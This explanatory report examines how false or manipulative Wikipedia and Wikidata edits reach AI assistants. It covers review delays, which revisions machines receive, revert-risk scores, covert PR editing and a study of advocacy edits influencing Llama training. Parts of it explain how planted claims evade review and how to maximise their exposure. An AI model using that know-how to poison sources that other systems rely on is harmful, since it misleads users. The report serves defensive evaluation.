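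The type of question matters more than the total number of Grokipedia citations. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports that The Guardian put more than a dozen questions to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, and got nine citations to Grokipedia. Tech Digest says these appeared in answers on relatively obscure subjects, not on heavily documented ones such as the attack on the US Capitol. One was for a claim about the historian Richard Evans that The Guardian had already shown to be false. Analysts also told Hart that chatbots tend to cite Grokipedia on niche questions. One said that ChatGPT often lists it among its first sources, whereas Google's AI Overviews usually cite it alongside several others.

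### Rarely checked, but also rarely read

Poor checking on small wikis may matter little for popular subjects, because assistants keep returning to the same few pages. Zhang and colleagues found that one research agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. A neglected wiki page on the same subject would have had little chance of being retrieved, however long its errors had gone uncorrected.

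The 263,000 ChatGPT answers that cited Grokipedia drew on about 95,000 of its pages, an average of fewer than three answers per page. This would be expected if people were asking about many obscure subjects and ChatGPT cited whatever page it could find. ChatGPT can cite a page that few people have read, and DiResta and Robertson describe millions of Grokipedia entries with no visits at all.

Here is an invented example of how the two effects combine. Suppose people ask an assistant about a famous company 100 times a day, and a false edit to its article lasts ten minutes. On average, they ask 0.7 questions while the error is up. If someone asks about an obscure company once a month, and a false edit to its page on a neglected wiki lasts three years, they ask 36 questions while the error is up. That is about 50 times as many, even though people ask about the famous company 3,000 times as often.

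If the obscure company has its own website and the assistant uses the wiki for only one answer in ten, the number of people who get the false answer falls from 36 to between three and four, which is still more than for the famous company. If nobody asks about the obscure company, the number is zero. If the wiki page is the only source, all 36 people may get the false answer and have no other online source to check it against.

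## Does reviewing edits before publication protect assistants?

Reviewing edits before publication protects an assistant that opens the ordinary web page, but mainly from obvious vandalism. Reviewers don't have to verify every fact, so a wrong founding year can pass. Review gives much less protection to software that gets a wiki's text in other ways, because most of Wikimedia's interfaces and feeds deliver the latest revision even if nobody has reviewed it.

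### How German Wikipedia holds edits back

German Wikipedia introduced flagged revisions in May 2008. Many of its editors saw the system as an alternative to closing prominent pages to newcomers, according to The Signpost's *Sighted revisions introduced on the German Wikipedia* (2008). Changes by trusted editors normally go public at once. A change by anyone else enters the page's history but waits in a queue until a trusted editor accepts, reverts or corrects it. Readers who aren't logged in see the last reviewed revision, while logged-in users see the newest one by default.

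German Wikipedia automatically gives trusted status to people with accounts once they have made 300 edits and written 30 edit comments, according to Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*. People without accounts never gain that status.

Suppose a visitor changes the founding year in the German article on Tarnbrook Scales from 1968 to 1958. The public still sees 1968. A trusted editor then fixes a comma without noticing the year. If the software published that fix automatically, the false year would go public with it. MediaWiki's *Extension:FlaggedRevs*, the manual for the software behind the system, says that an edit is reviewed automatically only if the previous revision was already reviewed. The comma fix therefore has to wait too, and the public page keeps both 1968 and the bad comma until someone reviews the changes.

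Templates are a weak point, because the software can automatically mark a change to a template as reviewed on the pages that use it. The manual warns that this could let bad versions through. It also says the system doesn't hold back material that a page draws from another wiki. A false year in Wikidata could presumably appear in a reviewed article this way.

Tran and colleagues count 24 language editions that adopted the software before Wikimedia stopped new installations in April 2017, citing technical problems and staffing costs. These editions don't all use it the same way. In a comment on *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2023), an editor pointed out that Finnish Wikipedia reviews edits after publication, so it doesn't hold them back.

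### Pending changes on selected English pages

English Wikipedia uses a narrower form called pending changes. Administrators turn it on for individual articles with persistent vandalism, copyright violations or improper claims about living people. According to Wikipedia's information page, they must not use it as a precaution and should avoid it on pages with very frequent edits. Relatively few articles have it. The English article about Tarnbrook has no history of trouble, so it wouldn't qualify, and the edit containing 1958 would go public immediately.

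On a page with pending changes, the software prompts a reviewer who makes an edit to deal with any waiting changes too. An edit by someone who isn't a reviewer joins the queue. If anybody, even a visitor without an account, restores the last accepted revision, the software accepts the result automatically.

In 2016, editors rejected a proposal to extend pending changes to all articles but approved a plan to let filters and bots hold back suspicious edits for review. The technical work stalled, and the plan has been dormant since November 2017.

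### Which revision a machine receives

An assistant that fetches the ordinary page live isn't logged in, so it should get the reviewed text. But as a commenter explained on Wikimedia Phabricator, the pending changes feature alters only which revision a visitor sees by default, and anyone can open the newer, unreviewed one from the page's history.

The table shows what each route delivers while an edit is waiting for review.

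| Route | Revision delivered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web page, not logged in | Last reviewed | Clear documentation |
| Page API | Latest | Documentation that doesn't discuss review |
| Raw-text request | Latest | A statement in a bug report |
| Enterprise feeds | Latest, with a review marker | Clear documentation |
| Dumps | Latest, or all revisions, depending on the file | Partly inferred from how the files are organised |

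Programs can use the page API to request an article by its title. According to the MediaWiki documentation on Mintlify, it returns the text of the latest revision. MediaWiki's *API:Parsing wikitext* describes another interface, which turns a page's code into readable text and accepts either a page or a particular revision. A program could therefore look up the last reviewed revision and request that one, but its developer would have to know that the wiki reviews edits and add this step.

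Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Data Dictionary* describes a field that shows whether the community has approved the latest revision. The feed omits this field both when its value is "false" and when it doesn't apply, so a missing field could mean either that an edit is waiting for review or that the wiki doesn't review edits. The feed also identifies the previous revision, but that revision may contain the same error. In the German Tarnbrook example, the latest revision is the comma fix and the one before it is the date change, so both give 1958.

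Wikimedia lets customers decide whether to use unreviewed edits. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that fields such as the review marker are not filters. A company that ignores the marker gets unreviewed text, just as it would if German Wikipedia did not review edits.

Tran and colleagues had to download two files for each wiki, one listing the revisions and another recording the reviews. Someone who downloads only the usual file of article text would presumably get the latest revision of each page, with nothing to show whether it had been reviewed.

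Google has shown vandalism from Hungarian Wikipedia's article on the footballer Alexandre Pato, although no reviewer ever accepted the edit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Google uses unsighted version of the page* includes a screenshot of search results in which the extract comes from the reviewed text but the panel of facts comes from the vandalised text. The person who reported the problem suspected that Google was requesting the raw text. A later commenter described a similar case on German Wikipedia, where only logged-in users could see the false text, and only for a few minutes, but Google showed it for longer.

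How Google got the text remains unclear. In the discussion about pending changes, a participant quoted a Wikimedia Foundation employee who confirmed that the "API feeds" still delivered the latest revision, and who expected Google to receive it. Nobody could identify the feeds. Wikipedia's essay on pending changes caveats makes the same claim about search engines without hedging, but it may rest on that discussion. The Hungarian screenshot is better evidence, but it is more than ten years old and doesn't show what Google does now.

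Wikimedia has made the same mistake. The previews that appear when a reader points at a link used to show a page's latest revision instead of its reviewed one, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Page previews show last revision instead of flagged revision* (2021). Developers changed the service behind the previews, starting with German Wikipedia. A user then found that a Hungarian preview still showed the unreviewed text, apparently because the service was using a stored copy.

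### A study of 17 language editions

Tran and colleagues measured what happened when 17 Wikipedias, including the German, Russian, Polish and Arabic editions, adopted flagged revisions. They compared the 12 months before each wiki's start date with the 12 months after. For each outcome, they estimated the wiki's existing trend, then tested for an immediate jump and a change in the trend. They expressed monthly counts in standard deviations (a measure of how much a count normally varies) so that large wikis wouldn't dominate the results.

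The table gives the immediate jumps. In the first two columns, "new" means the editor had just registered and was making a first edit.

| Outcome | No account | New | Returning | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits that had been visible | −1.78 | −1.76 | −0.35 | −1.27 |
| All reverted edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits reverted | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
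| All edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

Far fewer bad edits became visible, and most of the drop came from people whose edits the system holds for review. The share of edits that others reverted didn't clearly change for any group, so the prospect of review doesn't seem to have made people edit more carefully.

The figure of −1.78 standard deviations indicates an abrupt and consistent fall, but it doesn't show what share of all bad edits disappeared from view. If a wiki's count held steady at 500 a month, then fell halfway through the two years and stayed at the new level, the drop would be about two standard deviations whether the new level was 400 or zero.

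The definition of "visible" also makes the system look more effective. Once review began, the researchers treated edits by untrusted users as hidden until somebody accepted them. That is accurate for a logged-out reader of German Wikipedia, but not for a machine that reads the latest revision. It may also be wrong for Finnish Wikipedia, one of the 17.

The effect on participation was smaller. Edits by people without accounts fell by 0.63 standard deviations, and first edits by newly registered users didn't fall. According to the paper, this drop fails a stricter test that adjusts for the number of comparisons. But the reported p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if review had no effect) is 0.003, which is below the paper's limit of 0.00625, so the drop looks more solid than the paper suggests.

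Newcomers were slightly less likely to return after the change. Among registered newcomers whose first edits never became public, an estimated 67% returned before the change, and the share was about 2% lower afterwards. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a sudden change of 0.4 standard deviations in the monthly counts, so smaller losses could have gone undetected.

In 2018 and 2019, Hungarian Wikipedia tried showing unreviewed edits to everyone. Bayer reports that people without accounts edited more and the share of damaging edits rose by two to three percentage points. The Hungarian editors thought vandals were encouraged by seeing their edits in public. Hiding unreviewed edits may therefore prevent some vandalism as well as conceal it, but it may also discourage some honest contributions.

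### How long edits wait

Waiting times vary widely between wikis. German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* for 29 June 2024 gives a median wait of about 29 minutes for edits by people who weren't logged in, and a mean of almost 27 hours. Three quarters of these edits were reviewed within about two hours and ten minutes, but one in 20 waited more than three and a half days. On pages that still had edits in the queue, the oldest had been waiting nearly 13 days on average, because the easy cases had already been reviewed.

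Russian Wikipedia was much slower, with a median wait of more than 13 days when Tran and colleagues wrote their paper. It had 2,422 reviewers, compared with almost 20,000 on German Wikipedia. Bayer gave the same figure for the wait in 2023, but the backlog may have changed since.

English Wikipedia has far fewer edits to review because it requires review on so few pages. Wikipedia's guideline on reviewing pending changes lists 8,201 reviewers in addition to 822 administrators, and a bot counted no pages waiting for review on 19 February 2026. According to the information page, edits rarely wait longer than a day or two.

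A machine that reads the latest revision can copy a false edit for as long as the edit waits in the review queue. The vandalism in the Pato article stayed there for about three weeks. Logged-out readers couldn't see it on the page, so they had no reason to complain or fix it. Review may therefore expose these machines to a false edit for longer, while shortening or preventing exposure for ordinary readers.

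### What reviewers let through

Review works best against obvious vandalism, which stands out when a reviewer sees the old and new text side by side. The main gap is that edits from trusted accounts skip review. Two of the accounts that put the offensive picture in Donald Trump's article had been compromised, and a system like the German one would have published their edits immediately if the accounts had trusted status.

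Subtle changes are harder to stop. English Wikipedia's guideline describes review as a quick check, and reviewers "do not take responsibility for the correctness of edits they accept". If someone changes a fact without giving a new source, the reviewer should check whether the article's existing source supports the change, and may search for another. If the reviewer still can't tell whether the change is correct and has no good reason to suspect vandalism, they may accept it. The change to 1958 could easily pass if the article's only source for the year is a printed catalogue that the reviewer doesn't have.

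A reviewer can also approve a false edit without meaning to. Accepting the newest revision also accepts all the waiting edits before it, so a reviewer who looks only at the comma fix would publish the false year, 1958, too. Under the guideline, reviewers should first check how many people have edited the page. Once accepted, the false year also carries the marker that Enterprise customers might use to select safer text.

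Even so, with a queue, somebody has to look at each edit, which ordinary patrol doesn't guarantee. When the 17 wikis switched the system on, it also sent some older edits to reviewers, and the number of reverts rose sharply that month. Reviewers evidently rejected some edits that patrollers had left in place, though not all of these were necessarily false. No test like Magnus's seems to have measured how many plausible false claims reviewers accept.

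Review protects less against hoax articles. The Signpost describes the German system as holding back changes only on pages that already have a reviewed revision, and a new article has none. An established hoaxer may also have trusted status, in which case nobody has to approve their additions.

Review delays corrections too. Suppose a reviewer on a wiki with a 13-day wait has already accepted the false year 1958, and a reader without an account changes it back to 1968. An assistant that opens the public page could give the wrong year for another 13 days, while one that reads the latest revision would get the right year at once. Similarly, if Tarnbrook appoints a new chief executive and a newcomer updates the article, the public page keeps the old name until a reviewer accepts the edit.

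## Can an assistant tell whether a revision is trustworthy?

An assistant can often tell that an edit is risky, but the signals that come with a wiki page don't show whether a sentence is true. Most describe who made an edit, how long it has stood, or what usually happens to similar edits. They help identify obvious vandalism but are almost no help in detecting an established hoax.

The public page carries few of these signals, but companies that take Wikimedia's paid feeds get many more, which Wikimedia calls credibility signals. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists an article's protection status and number of watchers, a revision's revert-risk score and two citation scores, and the editor's account age, edit count and user groups. Wikimedia Enterprise stresses that none of them is an AI's decision about accuracy or truth. It suggests using the signals for search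 panels, assistants and model training, but it doesn't name an assistant maker that uses them, and no maker seems to have said publicly that it does.

### Age and later edits

The age of a revision is the time since the last edit to the page, and that edit may not have changed the sentence an assistant uses. If a bot repairs a link in the Tarnbrook article this morning, the revision is a few hours old, though most of the text may not have changed in ten years.

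The age of the sentence is more useful. Enterprise's data dictionary has no field for it, so a company would have to search the page history for the revision where the wording first appeared. It would also have to track individual words and numbers, because software that compares whole sentences would count an old sentence as new after someone added a comma. Software that ignores small differences would miss the change from 1968 to 1958 and still count the sentence as ten years old.

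Even when an assistant knows exactly how old a revision is, the age is weak evidence that the revision is true. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new claims are false, and within two days editors remove 42% of the false claims, the rate in Magnus's first test, and none of the true ones. About 12 false claims remain among 992, which lowers the share of false claims from 2% to 1.2%. An assistant that waited two days would still repeat more than half of the errors.

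A claim that has survived many later edits should be safer than one on a page that nobody has edited since. Wikimedia Enterprise holds that trust in an edit can only grow over several revisions, even if the most trusted editor made it. But people often fix one thing and ignore the rest, like the volunteer who corrected only the spelling in the false Seigenthaler biography. Later edits to the same paragraph would be better evidence for a claim than a bot's repair at the bottom of the page.

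Page views are even weaker evidence, because a reader who believes a false claim leaves no trace, and some long-lived hoaxes had many readers. The number of people watching a page is also weak evidence, since some may have stopped logging in years ago.

### The editor's record and protection

An editor's record predicts vandalism reasonably well, since people with thousands of accepted edits seldom start adding insults, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true. Zhemao, who invented the silver mine at Kashin, had a long record and an award. In the dispute over Evan Spiegel's photograph, favoring the established account over the temporary one would have meant choosing the wrong picture.

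Temporary accounts also make it harder to connect one person's edits, because they hide the editor's IP address. According to Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts, administrators and some other editors can still look up all the edits temporary accounts have made from one address, but a company that reads only the public record presumably can't.

Protection shows that administrators expected trouble, and it limits who could have made the latest edit. In Wikimedia Enterprise's sample data, for example, very new accounts can't edit the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics until 17 August 2024. But false text may have been on the page before protection began, and an unprotected article may be one that vandals haven't found. The same subject can also have a protected article in one language and an unprotected one in another.

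### Citations

Wikimedia Enterprise supplies two scores for citations, described in its *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models*. Reference Need estimates how much of an article lacks citations it ought to have. Reference Risk rates the sources the article does cite, partly by how long links to each website tend to survive on Wikipedia. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that method, finding that the time a website stays in articles helps predict its reliability, though less well in smaller languages.

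The false Tarnbrook year would not change either score. The visitor changed a digit and left the footnote in place, so the article's citations are the same. Reference Risk also combines all the references on a page, so one bad source in a long article may hardly affect it. And a reputable source can be wrong, as the newspapers cited for the MacMasters toaster were.

Human ratings of sources are limited too. English Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources rates only a few hundred websites, according to WikiCred's *WikiSignals.org*, which describes a tool that gives editors background data on more than 70,000 websites.

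Wikimedia Enterprise also counts the "citation needed" markers in each English Wikipedia article and suggests watching for a rise in that number. The count would have risen for the three claims that editors flagged but didn't remove in Magnus's test, but it covers the whole page, so it doesn't show which sentence is doubtful.

### What revert-risk scores predict

Wikimedia has two revert-risk models for Wikipedia articles. It trained both on past edits, using whether someone later reverted an edit as the label.

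One model is language-agnostic. It doesn't process the words, so it can work in any language edition. According to Meta-Wiki's *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, Wikimedia trained it on a year of edits, excluding those made by bots. Its inputs include changes in the number of references, images and links, along with the age of the editor's account, the editor's previous edits and the number of user groups the editor belongs to.

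Changing 1968 to 1958 doesn't alter the number of references, images or links, so the score depends mostly on who made the edit. If another visitor without an account changes the year back, the model gets nearly the same inputs and should give the correction about the same score as the error.

The other model covers 47 languages and does process the changed text. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.88, which means that the model scores a random reverted edit higher than a random unreverted one 88% of the time. But most edits are never reverted, so at a threshold that catches 75% of the reverted edits, only 28% of the edits it flags were reverted. The strongest single input was whether the editor was unregistered, and according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the models treat temporary accounts the same way as unregistered editors.

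Automoderator uses these scores to revert edits, and since November 2025 each wiki that runs it has been able to choose between the two models, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. But a threshold that suits one wiki may not suit another. Developers based their planned threshold for the multilingual model, 0.87, on data from Indonesian Wikipedia, then tried it on a week of edits to Simple English Wikipedia, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* records. Automoderator would have reverted more than 500 of the 4,508 edits, about as many as everyone on the wiki had reverted that week. One developer doubted that the editors were missing so many bad edits and concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that wiki. An assistant maker that applied a single threshold to every language would have the same problem.

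The models also go out of date. On English Wikipedia, the language-agnostic model loses about 1% of its precision each year it goes without retraining, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide a recommendation on the optimal retraining frequency for ML models* (2025).

The stated aim is to find edits that someone is likely to revert, whether or not the editor meant well, so better accuracy wouldn't make the scores a measure of truth. The training data counts a false claim as a good edit if nobody ever noticed it, and counts an accurate sentence about Jasenovac as a bad edit if the administrators who controlled Croatian Wikipedia removed it. Harmless edits can also score high. In Wikimedia Enterprise's Olympics sample, an editor with 1,632 edits had tried to simplify one cell of the article's fact box, and the model put the risk of a revert at 72%.

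The scores don't cover a hoax article when it is first created, because the models aren't meant for the first revision of a page. Another field partly fills that gap by showing whether an article carries an instruction that keeps search engines from indexing it. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, new articles carry this instruction until a volunteer has checked them or 90 days have passed. A hoax therefore loses this warning as soon as it passes its first check.

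### Judging the content of Wikidata edits

For Wikidata, Enterprise supplies revert-risk scores but neither of the citation scores. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) introduced the current model in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*. Wikidata stores a fact as an item, a property and a value, such as Bulgaria, anthem and the name of a song. They turned each change into a short piece of text so that one language model could process changes to both facts and descriptions. A second model then combined that model's output with details about the edit and its author.

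The researchers trained the system on edits from 2021 to 2023. To make reverts a better stand-in for vandalism, they left out self-reverts and edits from revert wars, which removed about 58% of the reverted edits. The system had an AUC of 0.924 on later edits. To find 99% of the vandalism, patrollers would need to check 29% of edits, compared with 55% under Wikimedia's older system, ORES.

The researchers also had an experienced editor judge 1,000 edits, and the system did about as well on these (0.932). But they excluded the edits the editor was unsure about, which left 755. Subtle alterations are probably over-represented among the excluded edits, so the result may be weak evidence of how well the system detects them.

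The paper also examines bias against unregistered and new editors. For each version, the table shows the rate at which it flagged these editors' edits, divided by the rate for the comparison group.

| Version | Unregistered, compared with registered | New, compared with experienced |
|---|---|---|
| ORES | 5.69 | 1.37 |
| Editor and edit details only | 4.09 | 1.15 |
| Content only | 2.07 | 1.08 |
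| Full system | 4.43 | 1.24 |

A ratio above 1 doesn't prove bias, because unregistered editors' changes do get reverted more often. However, the version that used only content was about as accurate as the one that used only details of the editor and edit, and its ratio for unregistered editors was half as high. The researchers still chose the full system, which was more accurate than either. The drawback for an assistant is that the full system is more likely to treat a newcomer's correction as suspicious.

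Reporters had found no edit matching Siri's "Despacito" answer, perhaps because they looked only at Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues reproduce a vandalised revision of Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria and name it as the cause. A false edit is therefore the most likely explanation, although their paper doesn't trace how the entry reached Siri.

Wikimedia Enterprise asked for the new model, and the model's scores have also been available as a public stream since July 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. The scores can be sensitive to technical details. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal* shows that one edit's score rose from 0.05 to 0.44 during testing when developers switched from a stored list of item names to live ones.

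### Waiting a day before using a risky edit

Suppose an assistant uses the newest revision if it has a low revert-risk score or is at least a day old, and otherwise uses the previous one. About 90% of reverts on English Wikipedia come within a day. If the revert-risk model flags 75% of the edits that editors later revert, this policy keeps roughly two thirds of them (0.75 × 0.90) away from users altogether. For each one it holds back, it also delays between two and three edits that nobody will revert.

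The policy works well on a simple case of vandalism. If someone replaces the Tarnbrook article with insults and the edit gets a score of 0.95, an assistant that answers a question two minutes later uses the previous revision. But if the vandal saved the page twice, the previous revision contains insults too. And if a newcomer repairs the page and the repair gets a high score, the assistant rejects the repair and uses the vandalised revision. It would be safer to go back through the history until a revision passes the test. Enterprise's feed gives only the identification number and size of the previous revision, so the company would need to have kept the older text or request it separately.

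If a scientist died this morning and someone without an account added the death to a little-read biography an hour ago, the policy may hold the edit back, and the assistant may keep describing the scientist as alive until tomorrow. The delay would probably be shorter on a famous person's page, because an experienced editor is likely to change something else within minutes. That editor's revision would get a low score and include the news of the death.

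The same mechanism can let a false claim through because the score covers only the latest change. If a trusted editor fixes a comma in the Tarnbrook article without noticing the false year, the new revision passes with 1958 still in it. The policy also can't distinguish a real death from a false report like the one about Sam Altman.

News events make this trade-off harder. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) found that both the number of edits to American politicians' pages and the revert risk of those edits rose around major events during the 2024 election. The policy would therefore hold back more edits just when people most want recent information. When Enterprise marks an article as breaking news, an assistant could look for a news report instead of waiting.

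The policy does not protect against a two-year-old hoax. The newest revision is either more than a day old or quite possibly a low-risk repair by a bot. Going back further doesn't help, because every revision from the past two years contains the hoax.

The effect on total exposure is therefore small. In the earlier example of 990 ten-minute edits and ten 30-day ones, a policy that flags three quarters of each group prevents about 124 hours of exposure from the short edits and 180 hours from the long ones. Together, that is about 4% of the 7,365 total hours.

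### Showing the date and checking the source

An assistant could also give users some of this information and let them decide. Wikimedia's design guidance for machine-generated text recommends showing the sources and not hiding uncertainty that affects people's trust or decisions. "According to a Wikipedia revision from 40 minutes ago" would be a useful warning next to a report of a death. The revision date could mislead users if it appeared next to Tarnbrook's founding year, because it might be the date of the comma fix. The date when the founding year was last changed would be more helpful, though most users would still need to know why it mattered.

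A single trust score is easier to read but leaves out more information. Kuznetsov, Novotny and colleagues tested a "Trust Gauge" that gave Wikipedia articles a score and explained it. For an assistant, such an explanation would have to make clear that a high score for an article doesn't mean every sentence in it is trustworthy.

Checking a claim against its cited source is slower, but it tests the claim itself. One of Enterprise's experimental formats links the footnotes in each paragraph to full details of the sources, including any web addresses. An assistant could follow the footnote after Tarnbrook's founding year, find 1968 in the company's catalogue and reject 1958, regardless of who made the edit or when.

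This won't always be possible, because the catalogue may exist only on paper or the link may be dead. The format connects footnotes to paragraphs rather than individual claims, so an assistant may also have to read several sources to check one date. An assistant would still miss circular citations. But one that opened Zhemao's mismatched footnote on medieval mining would have had good reason to doubt the silver mine.

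## Who edits Wikipedia to influence AI answers, and do the edits last?

Companies, governments and campaigners have organised edits to Wikipedia for about 20 years, mostly to influence its readers. The clearest link to AI comes from researchers who tested an animal-advocacy group's edits on small language models. Nobody seems to have measured how long such edits usually last, but in one well-documented case volunteers undid them only after journalists exposed them.

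### What the rules require

Conflict-of-interest editing means editing about oneself, an employer or a client, whether paid or unpaid. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline strongly discourages it but does not ban it. Anyone who edits for pay has to name the payer and the client, and declare other connections that bear on the work. The Wikimedia Foundation added this requirement to its terms of use in 2014, as The Signpost reported at the time. In 2013, volunteers investigated Wiki-PR, a firm that advertised a network of established Wikipedia editors, and more than 250 accounts lost their right to edit.

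Suppose Tarnbrook Scales hires a consultant to improve its article. The consultant should disclose the arrangement and propose changes on the article's talk page, where volunteers discuss it. A volunteer then decides whether to make them. Under the guideline, the volunteer should search for independent sources, check that nothing important is missing, and look for unnecessary detail that may be there to obscure something negative. Exceptions cover urgent corrections, such as removing a defamatory claim about oneself, and museums and similar bodies that pay someone to improve articles without promoting the institution.

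The disclosure appears on user pages, on talk pages or in edit summaries, but not in the article. An assistant that fetches the Tarnbrook article would therefore get the consultant's wording without learning who paid for it. A Munich court ruled in 2012 that companies that edit Wikipedia to influence customers are advertising covertly, and that readers can't be expected to look for disclosures on user and talk pages.

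### False, misleading and favourable edits

Suppose Tarnbrook once recalled a balance after an inspector found that it gave wrong weights. The consultant could change the article in several ways:

| Type of edit | Example | What a volunteer needs in order to object |
|---|---|---|
| False | The article now denies that there was a recall | A source that reports the recall |
| Misleading | The article mentions a "replacement programme", cites the company and leaves out the inspector's finding | Knowledge of the finding, and other editors' agreement that it belongs in the article |
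| Merely favourable | The article adds an award that Tarnbrook really won | An argument that the award is too minor to include |

Editors can use evidence to settle a dispute about a false edit. Disputes about misleading edits are harder to settle because every sentence may have a genuine source, and honest editors often disagree about balance. In Magnus's test of planted claims, one editor removed a claim and complained that it had no source, an objection a consultant can avoid by supplying one.

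In Search Engine Land's *How negative information spreads from Wikipedia into AI search*, Anthony Will, who runs a reputation-management firm, similarly complains that negative statements become extremely difficult to remove once they have a reputable source. Flattering statements with a reputable source are presumably hard to remove too. Deleted criticism is harder to notice than added praise, because the page looks complete to anyone who doesn't check its history.

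Checking the cited source would help an assistant reject a wrong founding year, but it wouldn't show that a paragraph is selective, because the source supports what the paragraph says. The assistant has to find the omitted facts elsewhere, which may be easier than overcoming a false statement. When an English article merely lacked a fact, the larger models in Ki and colleagues' test usually found it in the other article they were given.

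### Edits ordered through a London firm

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to edit clients' Wikipedia articles without disclosing it. The clients included the state of Qatar. Six former employees involved in some of the work said Qatar had asked for the edits, according to the Bureau's newsletter about the investigation, *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*. Portland used a middleman because its Wikipedia editing had been exposed once before.

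The Bureau found that edits to articles about Qatar added caveats to negative coverage, buried it under more favourable material, and obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Consultants removed criticism and independent evaluations from the article on AGRA, a Gates Foundation-backed organisation that promotes a "green revolution" in African farming, according to U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*. These edits are mostly misleading rather than false, since they hide or soften criticism.

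The Bureau also listed a Libyan government among the beneficiaries. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded when the Bureau contacted them. Beutler Ink's *Is time running out for Wikipedia?* (2026) dates the undisclosed editing to at least the early 2010s and mentions edits about Stella Artois beer and its association with domestic violence. Beutler Ink advises clients on Wikipedia, so it has a commercial interest in distinguishing its own work from undisclosed editing.

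The Bureau traced edits to a network of 26 accounts run by one person. Wikipedia eventually banned the accounts on suspicion of paid editing. U.S. Right to Know and The Elephant (2026), a Kenyan publication, report that volunteers reverted the AGRA edits only after the Bureau exposed them, so the edits seem to have stayed in the article after the ban. To repair the article, someone had to work out which accurate material was missing.

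Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that small, incremental changes are likely to last longer than blatant ones. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), he says such changes make a narrative credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable". The Bureau didn't measure how long small and large edits lasted, so his comparison rests on expert judgement.

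Two months later, an account on the social network X used the investigation as proof that Wikipedia was "corrupt to its core", and Elon Musk reposted it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* objected that the story had shown how difficult it is to make paid edits that break the rules. That may well be true of invented claims, but the story is less reassuring about omissions, and the Bureau couldn't have studied a network that nobody had caught.

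Volunteers acted faster in a case involving Peter Mandelson, whom the British government dismissed as ambassador to the United States in September 2025 over his links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Beutler Ink reports that the Bureau then found edits playing down those links and alerted Wikipedia's volunteers. The volunteers banned two accounts in January 2026 for undisclosed conflict-of-interest editing and restored the missing text. If the editing began after the dismissal, the changes lasted less than five months. But journalists prompted this repair too, so it is a poor guide to how long the edits would otherwise have lasted.

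Epstein paid for changes to his Wikipedia article, but other editors later undid them. The Signpost quotes a message complaining about the repeated fees. It also questions The Times's description of the work as "hacking", since anyone can edit the site.

### Was AI the target?

According to the Bureau's newsletter, Qatar wanted to keep readers from seeing the damaging material straight away. Much of Portland's reported editing predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Epstein died in 2019, so he can't have been trying to influence today's AI assistants. The connection with AI is an inference about the edits' consequences. U.S. Right to Know, for example, warns that the edited sources increasingly feed search engines and AI.

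Reputation firms now mention AI openly. Will describes a client whose Wikipedia article still presented old plagiarism claims as a "controversy" after they had been dismissed, and says that AI search engines repeated this. He advises companies not to edit their own pages but to seek accurate, positive coverage in reputable publications, which Wikipedia's editors may later cite. A client could then influence an article without making a conflict-of-interest edit. Will sells this kind of service and doesn't name the client, so readers can't check the example. Still, a company that asks for a change may be right.

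### An animal-advocacy project

Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, adds factual sections on animal welfare to articles about subjects such as McDonald's, the late American senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank. It has made 125 edits. Under Wikipedia's guideline, people who edit articles on issues they campaign about may have a conflict of interest, even if they are unpaid. The group's choice of subjects is selective, but that doesn't make its edits false or misleading.

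In 2026, researchers tested whether text from 118 of the edited articles could influence a language model. They took a version of Meta's Llama model with about one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and trained it further on 236 documents, half from the project and half ordinary Wikipedia text. For each document, they estimated how the model's predictions would have changed if the document had been left out of the training.

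On 80 questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents all came from the project. The researchers repeated the training five times with the documents in a different order and got the same result each time. On 90 other questions about the same subjects, such as how many stores the supermarket chain Aldi has, about five of the top ten came from the project, which is the number expected by chance.

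The researchers also trained one copy of the model on the animal-welfare text alone and another on the ordinary text alone, then compared their perplexity, where a lower score means better prediction. On animal-welfare text, the copy trained on the animal-welfare text scored 8.4, the other copy 12.4, and the original model 11.9. A separate test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama compared 36 of the project's sections with 36 others from the same articles. The project's sections made up 68% of the five most influential documents for animal-welfare questions and about half of those for the other questions.

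Unsurprisingly, training on animal-welfare text makes a model better at predicting such text. The researchers acknowledge that they measured predictions rather than conversations, so the tests don't show that a chatbot would judge McDonald's differently.

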